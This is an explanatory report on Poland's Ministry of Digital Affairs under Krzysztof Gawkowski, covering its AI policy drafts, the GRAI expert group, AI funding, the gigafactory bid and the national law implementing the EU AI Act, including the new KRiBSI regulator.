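# Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs under Krzysztof Gawkowski and its AI agenda

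## Who makes AI policy at the ministry, and who advises it?

Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) is responsible for digital policy, including artificial intelligence (AI). It writes the national AI programme, drafts the laws that apply the European Union's AI Act in Poland, and funds PLLuM, a family of Polish large language models meant partly for public offices. Governments led by the Law and Justice party founded the ministry in December 2015 and dissolved it in October 2020, moving its work to the Prime Minister's Chancellery. They re-established it on 1 May 2023.

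Krzysztof Gawkowski took over the ministry on 13 December 2023, when Donald Tusk's coalition came to power. He is a political scientist and writer who belonged to the Democratic Left Alliance from 2000 to 2018, joined the Spring party in 2019 and became a vice-chairman of New Left in 2021. He has sat in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, since 2019, and chaired the parliamentary club of The Left, one of the smaller coalition partners, until he entered the government. He is also a deputy prime minister, as are Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, the defence minister, and Radosław Sikorski, the foreign minister.

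That rank does not put him in charge of AI across the government. The November 2025 version of the ministry's AI programme, the AI Policy to 2030 (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2025), lists other departments' plans that were considered in drafting it. The defence ministry has its own AI strategy, which runs to 2039. The health ministry has an e-health programme, the education ministry a scheme for pupils' digital skills, and the National Centre for Research and Development a programme called Infostrateg. An earlier draft of the policy proposed centralising the ordering of AI systems for the public sector. PIIT, the chamber that represents Polish IT and telecommunications companies, objected in *Uwagi do Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji do 2030 roku* (2025) that each minister answers under the constitution for his or her own department. It said the digital minister can support projects elsewhere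 and enforce coordination through cabinet committees, but cannot dictate how other ministries carry out their investments.

Dariusz Standerski, a secretary of state (a senior deputy minister), oversees most of the ministry's AI work. He alone signed the foreword to the June 2025 consultation draft of Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku*, and he and Gawkowski both signed the one in the November version. The April 2026 impact assessment, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2026), names Standerski as the official responsible for the policy and Aleksandra Tomaszewska as director of the drafting department, Research and Innovation. Michał Gramatyka of Poland 2050, another coalition party, has been a deputy minister since December 2023.

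Pamela Krzypkowska, then an expert in Tomaszewska's department, briefed the Council for Digitalisation (Rada ds. Cyfryzacji), a separate advisory body, on the updated policy, according to the council's minutes. By September 2026 she was deputy head of the ministry's GovTech department, and Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* that she was the only candidate so far to chair KRiBSI, the new AI market regulator.

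Two research institutes give the ministry technical capacity that its departments lack. One is NASK, a state institute for computer networks and security, which opened a centre for research on AI safety in December 2024. NASK also builds tools, including a PLLuM-based legal assistant for officials. Standerski and the centre's director, Szymon Łukasik, presented the assistant in August 2026, when it was still in testing (Rzeczpospolita, *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników. „Musi być już precyzyjny”*, 2026). A month later, NASK said that the modules for searching the law and anonymising documents were ready to deploy (Rzeczpospolita, *Asystent AI pomoże urzędnikom w prawie. Pierwsze moduły są już gotowe*, 2026). The ministry also used NASK's report on teenagers and online pornography to justify a bill on protecting minors.

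The ministry told the Sejm, in reply to a question from the MP Piotr Górnikiewicz, that it had set up the research institute IDEAS jointly with the defence ministry. In its *Opinia Komitetu Informatyki Polskiej Akademii Nauk* (2026), the computer science committee of the Polish Academy of Sciences described IDEAS as geared to the needs of its two founding ministries and asked for more institutes like it.

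### GRAI, the volunteer expert group

For outside advice, the ministry has mainly relied on GRAI, the Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji). The group predates Gawkowski, and accounts of its beginning differ. In 2018, then digital minister Marek Zagórski invited outside experts to do unpaid preparatory work for a national AI strategy. Their report, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Założenia do strategii AI w Polsce* (2018), credits about 180 people. Many came from universities and state institutes, others from Google, Microsoft, IBM, Samsung and the Polish online marketplace Allegro. They worked in four groups covering the data economy, finance and development, education, and ethics and law.

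These groups look more like GRAI's forerunner than GRAI itself. The OECD's *Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry submitted by Poland's contact point to the OECD's database of AI policies, dates GRAI to 2020 and gives its purpose as helping to carry out that year's AI policy. 2020 is therefore the better date for GRAI, though such groups began in 2018. Some people were involved in both. Tomasz Klekowski, who in 2018 helped edit the education chapter and represented the employers' confederation Lewiatan, was leading GRAI by September 2022.

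At that point the group belonged to the Prime Minister's Chancellery, since the ministry did not exist. *GRAI*, an undated note by Fundacja Moje Państwo, a Polish foundation with a member in the group, places it under the deputy director of the Chancellery's Department of Innovative Solutions. The foundation's representative, Anna Wyszecka, was in a subgroup working out what rights and duties a supervisor of AI systems should have, years before Poland had one.

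Instytut Sobieskiego's *Rekomendacje GRAI* (2022) reports that the institute's expert Bartłomiej Michałowski told a GRAI meeting on 13 September 2022 that he fully supported the group's recommendations and that the government should have been acting on them for two years. GRAI moved to the ministry after it was re-established in May 2023. By late 2024 the ministry was publishing the group's work on its AI portal, sometimes calling it a working group on AI and the internet of things.

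Candidates apply to join the group by form, and the ministry admits them to particular sections. Politechnika Wrocławska's notice *Anna Lamek member of the Artificial Intelligence Working Group (GRAI)* reports that Lamek joined the sections on international cooperation and data for AI. It also lists the group's tasks, which match those of the Chancellery years. Members recommend conditions under which companies and public bodies can make more use of AI, propose projects, and plan educational campaigns about new technology. The OECD counts 350 experts in 14 subgroups. Other sections include or have included ethics and law, human rights and democracy, and updating the national AI policy.

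GRAI's members are unpaid, and nobody has to follow their advice; the OECD entry classes the initiative as non-binding. *Współpraca międzynarodowa w oparciu o godną zaufania Sztuczną Inteligencję* (2025), the newsletter of GRAI's international section, states in a footnote that its authors alone are responsible for the contents and that readers must not take their views for the government's position. The ministry gets a large pool of expertise at little cost, but members need another income, and some represent an industry with an interest in the outcome. PIIT, for example, has had people in the group.

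### What the group has produced

GRAI's best-known work under Gawkowski is the expert paper on updating Poland's AI policy, which the ministry announced on 16 December 2024. A month earlier, Standerski had invited other experts to join a consultation panel to help GRAI with the update. The panel met on 15 November to discuss assumptions and directions for AI in Poland.

The announcement on Gov.pl, the government's website, opened with the claim that AI could raise Polish GDP by 8% within a decade. It gave no source or method and did not explain whether this meant 8% above the level GDP would otherwise reach. Other estimates help show whether the figure is plausible. The World Bank's *AI could boost Poland's economy by up to 12% by 2035* (2026) gives a range of 1.3% to 12.1% of real GDP, depending on how quickly firms invest, how fast workers adapt and what the government does. Implement Consulting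 Group's *The AI opportunity for eGovernment in Poland* (2025), produced for Google, puts the gain at 5%, or 150 to 170 billion złoty a year, after ten years of generative AI. The firm's earlier *The economic opportunity of Generative AI in Poland* (2024) modelled both widespread adoption and a "leapfrog" scenario in which Poland adopts the technology faster or more powerfully.

GRAI's 8% is therefore in the upper half of the range that economists consider possible. It would be reasonable as the result of a good scenario, but little evidence supports it as a forecast. The top of the World Bank's range is nine times the bottom, which is a good reason not to quote any single figure.

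A second, more practical paper from the same month reviewed openly available Polish language resources that could be used for AI in business. Developers need such resources, which include text collections and dictionaries, to train and test models in Polish, and English-language models are no substitute for them.

In February 2025 the ministry published GRAI members' views on Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI. These include subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by the police in public places. Dota Szymborska, an ethicist and deputy leader of the section on human rights and democracy, collected the statements around the time the bans took effect on 2 February. The ministry presented them as "various perspectives", not as a single GRAI position.

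The newsletters range even more widely. GRAI's February 2025 issue had ten texts, including a summary of the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5, a sceptical piece on the American Stargate computing project and a note on quantum computing in Australia. The April issue had seven. One compared the ministry's own bill on protecting minors online with Australian and Chinese rules. Another reported a proposal by Polish experts, backed by PIIT, that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models should cover only risks for which tested technical or managerial remedies already exist. This would have spared developers duties they could not yet fulfil, but also left the least understood risks outside the code.

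Gov.pl lists other work from these months, including a paper on Poland's rules for making public IT systems work together and a conference that members organised on their own initiative at the ministry on 9 June 2025. Much of this output is education and commentary, and only a small part consists of specific requests to the government. The policy paper is the best test of the group's influence.

### How much reached the AI Policy

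The November 2025 version of the AI Policy to 2030 lists "substantive recommendations" by GRAI's policy section among its inputs. This is probably the December 2024 paper, listed under its formal title. A footnote on the opening page also cites that paper, but only to support the general statement that AI is changing business models, supply chains and social relations. The draft that the ministry posted on Gov.pl in spring 2026 keeps both the statement and the footnote. Neither the footnote nor the list of inputs connects a GRAI recommendation to a measure in the policy.

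Policy has poorly matched the specific recommendations that can be traced. GRAI wanted manufacturing, agriculture and construction among the key sectors for AI. The June 2025 draft left out all three and included financial services. PIIT thought financial services needed no state help, though in the same comments it urged the government to concentrate on strengths such as gaming, e-commerce and fintech. GRAI had also advised the government to create more research institutes like IDEAS, and in May 2026 the Academy of Sciences committee was still asking for them. A third recommendation concerned a Polish technology agenda to promote in EU rule-making. PIIT, too, wanted the policy to measure progress on this, but found no such indicator in the draft.

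PIIT's larger complaint, dated 30 June 2025, was about procedure. The chamber compared the draft with GRAI's papers and could not tell which proposals the ministry had accepted or rejected, or why. The form for GRAI members' comments had a space for the ministry's position, but according to PIIT, the ministry had not filled it in for a single comment. On behalf of its representatives in the group, the chamber warned that this could be a sign that unpaid work done for the ministry was being marginalised. It asked for an annex or a white paper listing what the ministry had adopted and rejected, with reasons.

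In his foreword to the June draft, Standerski had promised to consider every comment, but that promise concerned the public consultation, and the blank spaces belonged to GRAI's separate round of comments. The November version's table of contents lists no annex of the kind PIIT wanted. It is unclear whether the ministry answered the chamber in some other way.

PIIT is a lobby that did not get the list of sectors it wanted, so it has reason to complain about procedure, but groups with different interests had the same experience. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska (2026), which campaigns for open government, had sent the ministry eleven recommendations, mostly on transparency and oversight where public bodies use AI. In May 2026 it wrote that the new draft did not reflect them to any significant degree. The Academy committee also said that the ministry had not used its earlier comments, although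 it welcomed the prominence that the draft gave to research, universities and the emigration of specialists. The ministry clearly gathers a great deal of advice, but it rarely shows its advisers what it did with their input, even though volunteers can expect little else in return.

GRAI continued after the dispute. The OECD entry listed it as active in December 2025, and Politechnika Wrocławska (2026) announced Lamek's admission to the group in March 2026. That announcement is the latest firm evidence of activity, so it is unclear whether GRAI was still meeting at the end of 2026. By then, the new regulator, Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji, had begun recruiting for its own advisory body, the Social Council on AI.

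## What has the ministry planned and paid for?

The ministry's central plan for AI is the AI Policy to 2030. The government does not appear to have adopted it by December 2026, a year and a half after the ministry first made a draft public. In the meantime, the ministry has paid for language models and supercomputers from the state budget and EU programmes.

### The AI Policy to 2030

GRAI's members saw the draft first, from 8 to 23 May 2025. The public could comment from 5 June to 1 July. According to the ministry's impact assessment, nearly 200 individuals and representatives of universities, companies, local authorities and NGOs proposed about 1,000 changes. The ministry published a compilation of the comments but called the process a "pre-consultation".

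The November 2025 version was about a third longer and milder in places. In June the ministry had written that Polish companies were not among the leaders of digital transformation, but in November it wrote that they were still working to become leaders. The underlying statistics had not changed. In 2024, 5.9% of Polish firms used AI, a lower share than in any other EU country except Romania.

Formal consultation began only on 15 April 2026, when the ministry posted *Uchwała w sprawie ustanowienia „Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce”* (2026), a draft resolution of the Polish cabinet (Rada Ministrów, or Council of Ministers). The resolution would establish the new policy and repeal the one of December 2020, but its number and date are blank. In a letter that day, Standerski (2026) asked for comments and warned that he would treat silence as a decision not to give an opinion.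 Bankier.pl's *Przedsiębiorcy chcą „ulgi na adopcję AI”* (2026) reported that AI Chamber, an association of companies, was commenting in June on what was still a draft. There is no sign that the resolution has been signed since then, and if it has not, the 2020 policy remains in force.

Tadeusz Woźniak, an MP, asked how the government's vision for AI translated into decisions about money, organisation and law. Standerski (2026) replied on 1 April that the government would make those decisions while carrying out the policy, after adopting it. The delay in adoption therefore postpones those decisions and leaves the targets non-binding.

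The text attached to the draft resolution, Rada Ministrów's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 r*, has five goals, each with targets for 2030:

- A coordinated AI "ecosystem". Computing power for AI in PLGrid, the national network of supercomputers, is to grow from 3 to 40 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second).
- A population with better AI skills. At least 30% of Poles are to have above-basic practical skills, and universities are to produce 80% more graduates in AI-related subjects and 50% more doctorates.
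- An efficient state. At least 80% of bodies that perform public tasks are to use AI tools, at least 1,000 are to have piloted PLLuM, and court proceedings are to be at least 30% shorter.
- More AI in business. At least 34% of small and medium-sized companies are to use it, and 50 firms a year are to test products in regulatory sandboxes, where a supervisor guides the trial.
- Trustworthy AI. Public trust is to rise by at least 20%, and there is to be a public tool against disinformation.

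The ministry also wants Poland to reach the top 10 to 20 in three international rankings, where it now stands 36th, 34th and 24th. The last ranking covers only 36 countries.

The target for companies, 34% using AI by 2030, is the easiest to check. By Standerski's figures, 8.7% of firms used AI in 2025, up 2.8 percentage points in a year. Reaching the target would take about five points every year. Standerski applied it to all companies, while the draft applies it to small and medium-sized ones, so it is unclear which firms' progress the ministry would measure. Apparently nobody reconciled the draft's chapters on problems and goals. The draft still includes an older forecast that only 6.8% of firms would use AI in 2030, against an older target of 10%. Polish firms had passed that forecast before the ministry posted the April version.

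Some of the other indicators would be hard to interpret even with good data. Firms that create AI are to generate at least 1% of GDP, but the ministry would identify them by an industrial code, 62.01.Z, that covers all computer programming, so growth in ordinary software would count towards the target. The indicator for organisations with rules on the transparent use of AI has a number (zero) as its baseline and a percentage (50%) as its target. NASK was to carry out 100 audits a year from 2026 on the safety and ethics of organisations using AI, but late adoption of the programme may already have made it miss the first year.

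The digital minister would be responsible for carrying out the policy, supervised by the cabinet's Committee for Digitalisation. Each year he would publish a progress report by the end of March and review the policy with the rest of the cabinet. A monitoring committee that includes NGOs would advise him. Woźniak had asked about a strong central body for AI, with private companies taking part. Standerski answered, in effect, that the minister would do the coordinating. Other departments would carry out their own tasks "using their own resources", so the minister would have little to bargain with if one of them fell behind.

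Critics of the June 2025 draft mostly complained that it did not set priorities. PIIT (2025) called the selection of key sectors "very superficial and disappointing". It wanted the ministry to judge the policy by Poland's competitiveness and to treat the European Commission's "AI Continent" plan as a tool, not as the measure of Polish ambitions. The ministry changed little on either point. Its April 2026 impact assessment lists sectors including energy, e-commerce, cybersecurity, financial services and transport, but still omits manufacturing, agriculture and construction, which GRAI had wanted. The business chapter is still called "Heart of the AI Continent".

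Schools are getting AI laboratories under KPO, the EU-financed National Recovery Plan. PTI (2025), a society of computing professionals, argued that the equipment was not enough, because in 95% of cases nobody knew how to use it effectively. It also found too little on anonymised medical and genetic data, and wanted changes to health law. The April draft partly addresses the point about data with a passage on preparing for the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that will allow researchers to reuse health records for defined purposes. However, the EU sets the timetable for that regulation, and PTI had asked for Polish legislation as well.

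In June 2026, AI Chamber asked for tax relief for companies that adopt AI and for a concise operational plan that business owners could understand. The draft's financing chapter relies on grants, EU programmes and venture capital, and includes no tax relief. For the operational plan, the ministry promises a timetable within three months of the draft's adoption. This order is reasonable, but companies must wait for the cabinet to act before they learn the schedule.

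### The State Digitalisation Strategy

On 9 June 2026 the cabinet adopted the State Digitalisation Strategy by Resolution 130. Tusk signed it, and the official gazette published it on 18 June as Rada Ministrów's *Strategia Cyfryzacji Państwa* (2026). The strategy runs to 2035 and covers all of digital government. Interia Biznes' *Przyjęto nową strategię cyfryzacji państwa* (2026) highlights its aim of making key public services fully digital by 2030.

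Gawkowski and Standerski had cited the strategy in their foreword to the November version of the AI policy, seven months before the cabinet adopted the strategy, writing that in it "we indicated" that AI was a key area. The two documents are meant to fit together, and Standerski listed both among those that share the 34% target for companies in 2030 and a 50% target for 2035. He also drew on the draft strategy for plans well beyond AI, such as support for open-source software. The government has formally committed itself to AI as one part of digitalisation, but not yet to the detailed AI programme, with its indicators and responsible bodies.

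### Money for AI and money for everything digital

The AI policy has no single budget. Its financing chapter lists programmes, many of which would exist without the policy, with sums ranging from tens of millions of złoty to almost 14 billion. The table includes only money intended specifically for AI. The figures come from the April 2026 Council of Ministers draft, except for the total cost and opening date of the AI factories, which Standerski gave the Sejm that month.

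| Purpose | Sum | Source | Stage in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish language models | PLN 33 million so far | State budget | Allocated |
| Further work on language models | PLN 20–30 million a year | State budget | Announced |
| Two AI factories | €170 million | Half EU, half state budget | Sites approved, opening planned for 2027 |
| The ministry's other AI spending | Over PLN 100 million in 2025, a similar sum in 2026 | State budget | 2025 spent, 2026 planned |
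| Facilities for testing AI | PLN 64.3 million | EU funds | Available |
| AI in institutions and companies | PLN 200 million | EU funds | Announced |
| Venture capital funds for AI | No sum given | Not specified | Announced |

From the state budget alone, this comes to more than PLN 160 million in 2025 and a planned PLN 280 to 290 million in 2026. Most of the increase is for two AI factories, PIAST in Poznań and GAIA in Kraków, which are supercomputing centres that also help companies, researchers and public offices use the machines. The state allocated PLN 60 million to them in 2025 and planned another PLN 162 million for 2026. Poland's half of the €170 million is about PLN 367 million at the exchange rate the ministry used in April, which would leave roughly PLN 145 million for later years. The factories are the ministry's most solid large investment in AI, with approved sites, a shared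 budget and a date, but nobody can use them yet.

PLLuM is further along and far cheaper. In both November 2025 and April 2026, the ministry said it had allocated PLN 33 million "so far" to language models in general, not only PLLuM. Either it allocated nothing new between those dates or it did not update the text.

The April draft describes a Council of AI Funds but gives it no money of its own. The digital, science and defence ministers set up the council by agreement with two state financial institutions and two research funding agencies. Its job is to give opinions on whether AI spending is justified and to steer money towards selected projects. It is labelled the council of the "Fund" in one diagram and of the "Funds" in another, which may be left over from an earlier plan for a single fund. The nearest thing to an AI fund with capital is PFR Deep Tech, run by the investment arm of the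 state-owned Polish Development Fund. It has PLN 300 million of public money, which private investors are to at least double, but it backs new technologies in general, not just AI.

The KPO package of July 2025 was worth €650 million (about PLN 2.8 billion), around ten times what the ministry planned to spend on AI from the state budget in 2026. It is unclear how much of the package is for AI and how much the government has put under contract, so this report counts it as an announcement. The PLN 1 billion pledged for digital skills is, as its name indicates, general digital spending. Some of it may pay for AI courses, but there is no basis for adding the whole sum to an AI total.

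The financing chapter has the same problem. Its biggest item is the SMART path, a PLN 13.8 billion competition for company projects that can include AI. In November the ministry had put the same scheme at PLN 1.3 billion. The most likely explanation is that one figure covers a single call for applications and the other the whole scheme, since nothing suggests a tenfold increase in five months. Another PLN 4.3 billion, from KPO, is for digital health care. Hospitals competed for PLN 3.1 billion of it, which they can spend on AI tools, but also on digitising records, connecting their IT systems and improving cybersecurity. This is one of the items least specific to AI on the list, but also one of the most advanced, because the government has already distributed these funds and the projects are under way.

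### The gigafactory

An AI gigafactory is a much larger computing centre, built under an EU programme to train and run the most advanced models. Poland's 2025 bid was for a project costing about PLN 5 billion, almost PLN 2 billion of it public money. The plan was for about 30,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, spread over five cities. In its policy drafts, the ministry calls the project the Baltic AI GigaFactory and presents it as a joint venture with Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia.

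On 14 July 2026 the cabinet adopted a resolution with a quite different arrangement. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa buduje potęgę AI. Polska chce inwestycji wartej ponad 10 mld zł* (2026), a private consortium would design, build and run the centre and bear the whole investment, which could exceed PLN 10 billion. Poland instead guarantees to buy €100 million of AI services from 2028 to 2033, and the EU is to contribute the same amount.

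The state has thus gone from co-investor to customer. Its €100 million guarantee is about PLN 430 million, or some 4% of a PLN 10 billion project. Even with the EU's share, public purchases would come to less than half of the public money in the 2025 bid. Standerski described the guarantee as a Polish "contribution" to the largest computing centre in the country's history, but it is closer to an advance order. It helps a consortium to borrow and plan by assuring it of at least one client in its early years, but it does not pay for construction. Averaged over six years, it is also less per year than the ministry planned to spend on the two AI factories in 2026.

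This change follows more from the EU programme's rules than from a decision in Warsaw. Under those rules, member states and the EU guarantee early purchases, and EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, chooses the consortia. Rzeczpospolita had earlier reported that the Commission wanted to change how it selected them, and presented this as an obstacle to the Polish project. The new arrangement is safer for taxpayers because the consortium carries the risk of delays and cost overruns, but the state would have less say over a centre that the ministry justifies partly on grounds of digital sovereignty.

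The centre's price appears to have doubled mostly because the project grew. The centre would now start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 Nvidia H100 processors and grow to at least 75,000. At full size, PLN 10 billion works out at about PLN 133,000 per processor, compared with about PLN 167,000 in the 2025 bid. Before the resolution, Rzeczpospolita published another figure, €3 billion for 100,000 GPUs, which is roughly PLN 130,000 each. The comparisons are rough because a newer chip can do the work of several H100s and the totals may include different buildings and power connections.

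Do Rzeczy's *Gigafabryka AI w Polsce?* (2026), citing the ministry, reported that the resolution made it possible for Poland to take part. It did not win Poland a site. The EU opened its call for seven gigafactories on 30 July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Four are to be medium-sized and three large, and Poland is seeking a medium-sized one.

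Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reported that the EU hoped to raise over €10 billion of public money, including the member states' share, and €20 billion of private money. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) put the combined €30 billion in its headline but noted that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. Poland's terms fit the €1 billion figure better. If each of the seven sites got €100 million from the EU, the total would be €700 million, though the large sites may well get more.

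The Polish guarantee has been adopted, but the gigafactory is still a proposal. EuroHPC does not seem to have announced any winners as of early December 2026, and it is unclear whether a consortium has bid to build in Poland. In July the ministry was discussing mutual purchase commitments with other countries, which would improve Poland's chances and give Polish users access to a gigafactory elsewhere in Europe even if Poland is not selected.

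### AI in public offices

The ministry's plan for public offices centres on AI HUB Poland, a shared platform that would offer Polish language models, ready-made tools, a place to test both and examples of earlier deployments. The supercomputing centres in Kraków and Poznań would supply the computing power. The platform should spare a small town hall the cost of developing its own system. PLLuM would be one of the main models, alongside Bielik, another open Polish model.

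It is hard to tell how close offices are to the target of 1,000 PLLuM pilots. In April 2026 Standerski cited a series of agreements with local authorities as evidence of progress but gave no number. An agreement also comes well before regular use. NASK said in September 2026 that parts of its PLLuM-based legal assistant had reached the end of development but were not yet used in everyday office work.

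Most of the policy's targets for the state would not show whether such tools help. An office with a little-used chatbot could count towards the 80% of offices that are meant to use AI, and a pilot counts whether it succeeds or fails. The target of making court proceedings 30% shorter is better because people would notice the result, although courts could also become faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

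Gawkowski has made a much bigger claim for ExtrAct, a document system in the town of Międzyzdroje, saying it cuts officials' work fivefold. No published measurement seems to support this. A useful one would time officials on similar documents with and without the system, including time spent checking and correcting its output. It would also separate a single step, such as copying data from a form, from the whole case. A fivefold gain on one step is plausible, but if that step takes up a quarter of an official's time on a case, the whole case takes only 20% less time. Without such details, one town's figure is not a sound basis for estimating what AI would save in a thousand offices.

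## How has the ministry put the EU AI Act into effect, and what has it asked Brussels to change?

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds Polish companies and public offices without a Polish law. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment and education, and makes companies tell people when they are dealing with AI. It leaves most enforcement to member states. Each country must choose an authority to supervise the market, another to approve the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and a single point of contact for Brussels. Each country must also have its own procedures for inspections, complaints and fines. Poland has set these up through the Act on AI systems, which the ministry drafted.

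### From draft to law

The ministry held its first consultation in April 2024, before the AI Act was in force, and fifty organisations took part. In reply to two MPs, Standerski (2025) wrote that the first draft, published on 16 October 2024, drew more than 2,000 comments from 110 organisations and individuals.

The Polish Chamber of Commerce (Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza) rejected the ministry's draft law on AI systems outright. In its *Opinia Krajowej Izby Gospodarczej do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, it objected that the ministry had modelled the new regulator on KNF, the financial supervisor. KNF was formed in 2006 from three experienced agencies, for a market that already had precise rules. The chamber wanted the AI body to bring companies and researchers together first and supervise them later. It also saw no need to hurry, since the AI Act would apply anyway.

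A second draft followed on 10 February 2025, which simplified supervision and changed the regulator's composition. On 28 September 2025 Standerski wrote that the ministry planned to send the bill to the cabinet and then to parliament in the third quarter, which ended on 30 September. The cabinet approved it only in spring 2026, according to TVP Info's *Powstanie nowy organ nadzoru nad AI*.

Parliament was much faster. The Sejm passed the bill on 11 June by 421 votes to 3, with 18 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm przyjął ustawę o sztucznej inteligencji* (2026). The Senate, the upper house, then proposed at least 22 amendments, which a Sejm committee considered on 2 July (Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026)). President Karol Nawrocki signed the law on 24 July, and the official gazette published it three days later (Dziennik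 Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026)).

| Date | What began under EU law | Where the Polish law stood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act in force | First consultation finished, no draft |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI | First draft under revision |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on national authorities, fines and general-purpose models | Bill not yet before the cabinet |
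| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties | Signed, in force nine days later |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on "undressing" apps and tools that create child sexual abuse images | Inspections, complaints and fines available since 28 October |

Poland therefore went almost fifteen months, from August 2025 to late October 2026, without the enforcement system that EU law required. As the chamber of commerce had said, the late Polish law did not release companies from their duties. They still had to obey the bans, on which GRAI's members had published their views in February 2025. But an employee who thought an employer was breaking the bans had no Polish AI regulator to turn to, so the delay mostly hurt people who wanted the rules enforced.

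### How KRiBSI works

KRiBSI has seven members. The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and the chair appoints two deputies from a shortlist drawn up after an open competition. The other four members come from the competition and consumer authority, KNF, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator, and are not paid for this work. The data protection authority has no seat, although many AI systems process personal data. It gives opinions on sandbox projects and names one of the five people who shortlist the deputies.

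At least five KRiBSI members must take part in a vote. Until the deputies join, the chair and the four agency members make exactly five, so KRiBSI cannot take a decision if one of them is missing, though members can meet and vote remotely. The panel that shortlists deputies must include someone from the Social Council, KRiBSI's advisory body, which KRiBSI was only starting to recruit in autumn 2026.

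KRiBSI normally inspects companies and public offices remotely, after seven days' notice. If it has good reason to suspect harm to people's lives, health, safety or fundamental rights, it can skip the notice and inspect on site. Inspectors can demand documents, emails and access to computer systems. An organisation that has broken the rules usually gets at least 30 days to fix the violation. If it does not, KRiBSI can open formal proceedings, which may last six months and end in an order or a fine. When a system directly endangers people, KRiBSI has seven days to act and can order the operator to stop using it or withdraw it from the market.

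The Polish law refers to the AI Act for the size of fines. The maximum for banned uses of AI is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, it is €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies.

A company that stops the breach and discloses everything about it can negotiate a settlement that cuts the fine by 20% to 70%, or by 30% to 90% if it reported itself. KRiBSI cannot settle if the breach caused death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. That list does not include violations of fundamental rights, so a company whose system discriminated against job applicants could still negotiate a lower fine.

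Companies can appeal to the Court of Competition and Consumer Protection in Warsaw, and do not have to pay the fine while the appeal is pending. It is less certain who will hear final appeals. Rzeczpospolita reported that the Supreme Court wanted its Chamber of Extraordinary Control to hear them, but the EU's Court of Justice does not regard that chamber as an independent court.

Since 28 October, any person or organisation has been able to complain to KRiBSI about an AI system, whether or not it affected them. They must describe the system, the facts and why they think it breaks the law. KRiBSI opens proceedings if it finds a possible breach, but the Act sets no specific deadline for reviewing complaints. The complainant does not become a party to the case. The ministry's impact assessment described complaints as ending in a decision that can be taken to court, but under the final text apparently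 only the accused company can do so.

KRiBSI has no authority over defence or the intelligence services. The prime minister, or the minister who coordinates the services if there is one, checks how they use AI.

### Asking the regulator in advance

Gabriela Bar, a technology lawyer, told Rzeczpospolita (*Ustawa o AI weszła już w życie*, 2026) that companies often have more trouble applying the AI Act's very general rules to a specific product than dealing with gaps in the Act. She thought the individual opinions provided for in the Polish law might be one of its most practical tools.

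Suppose a small company plans to sell a program that removes names and photographs from job applications before a recruiter reads them. The AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk but exempts some that only do a narrow preparatory task, and the company believes its program qualifies. On 1 March it sends KRiBSI a full description of the program, its own legal reading and a fee of 150 złoty. KRiBSI has 30 days to reply, until 31 March, or 60 days, until 30 April, if it tells the company that the case is especially complicated. If KRiBSI agrees with the company, the company's reading stands. The reading also stands if KRiBSI misses the deadline, and KRiBSI then has to return the fee.

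The opinion binds KRiBSI and any other authority it consulted, but only for the program as described. If the company later adds a feature that ranks candidates, it needs a new opinion. KRiBSI can correct a mistaken opinion, for example after a court ruling or new EU guidelines, but the company must not suffer for having followed the old one. KRiBSI publishes its opinions without confidential details, so other companies can use them.

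The rule on silence protects companies from a slow regulator at the expense of people affected by their products. If KRiBSI has too few staff, a company's aggressive reading of the law could stand because KRiBSI did not reply in time, and the job applicants in this example would have no say. The risk is probably highest in the first months, while the ministry is still recruiting KRiBSI's staff.

### The regulatory sandbox

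In the sandbox, companies and public bodies can test an AI system for six to twelve months under KRiBSI's supervision. They can get help complying with the AI Act or a temporary exemption from certain requirements, such as those on technical documentation, training data and conformity assessment. KRiBSI chooses participants by competition and limits how many people their tests may affect. Small and medium-sized companies take part for free, while local authorities pay at most twice the monthly minimum wage and larger companies at most four times that wage. Participants who finish have 90 days to ask for an individual opinion. KRiBSI must issue it within 14 days, but in their case its silence does not count as agreement.

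The AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In July, Standerski told Rzeczpospolita (*Polska komisja ds. AI rozpocznie pracę w listopadzie*, 2026) that launching the Polish one would take three months and that companies would get the full range of services from the start. The ministry had dropped the idea of a pilot that would have offered companies only some services for the first six months. Standerski's timetable was optimistic, because the Digital Poland Projects Centre, a state agency, did not open a call to build the sandbox's website and secure testing environment until August. In early November, KRiBSI's homepage did not mention a competition for places.

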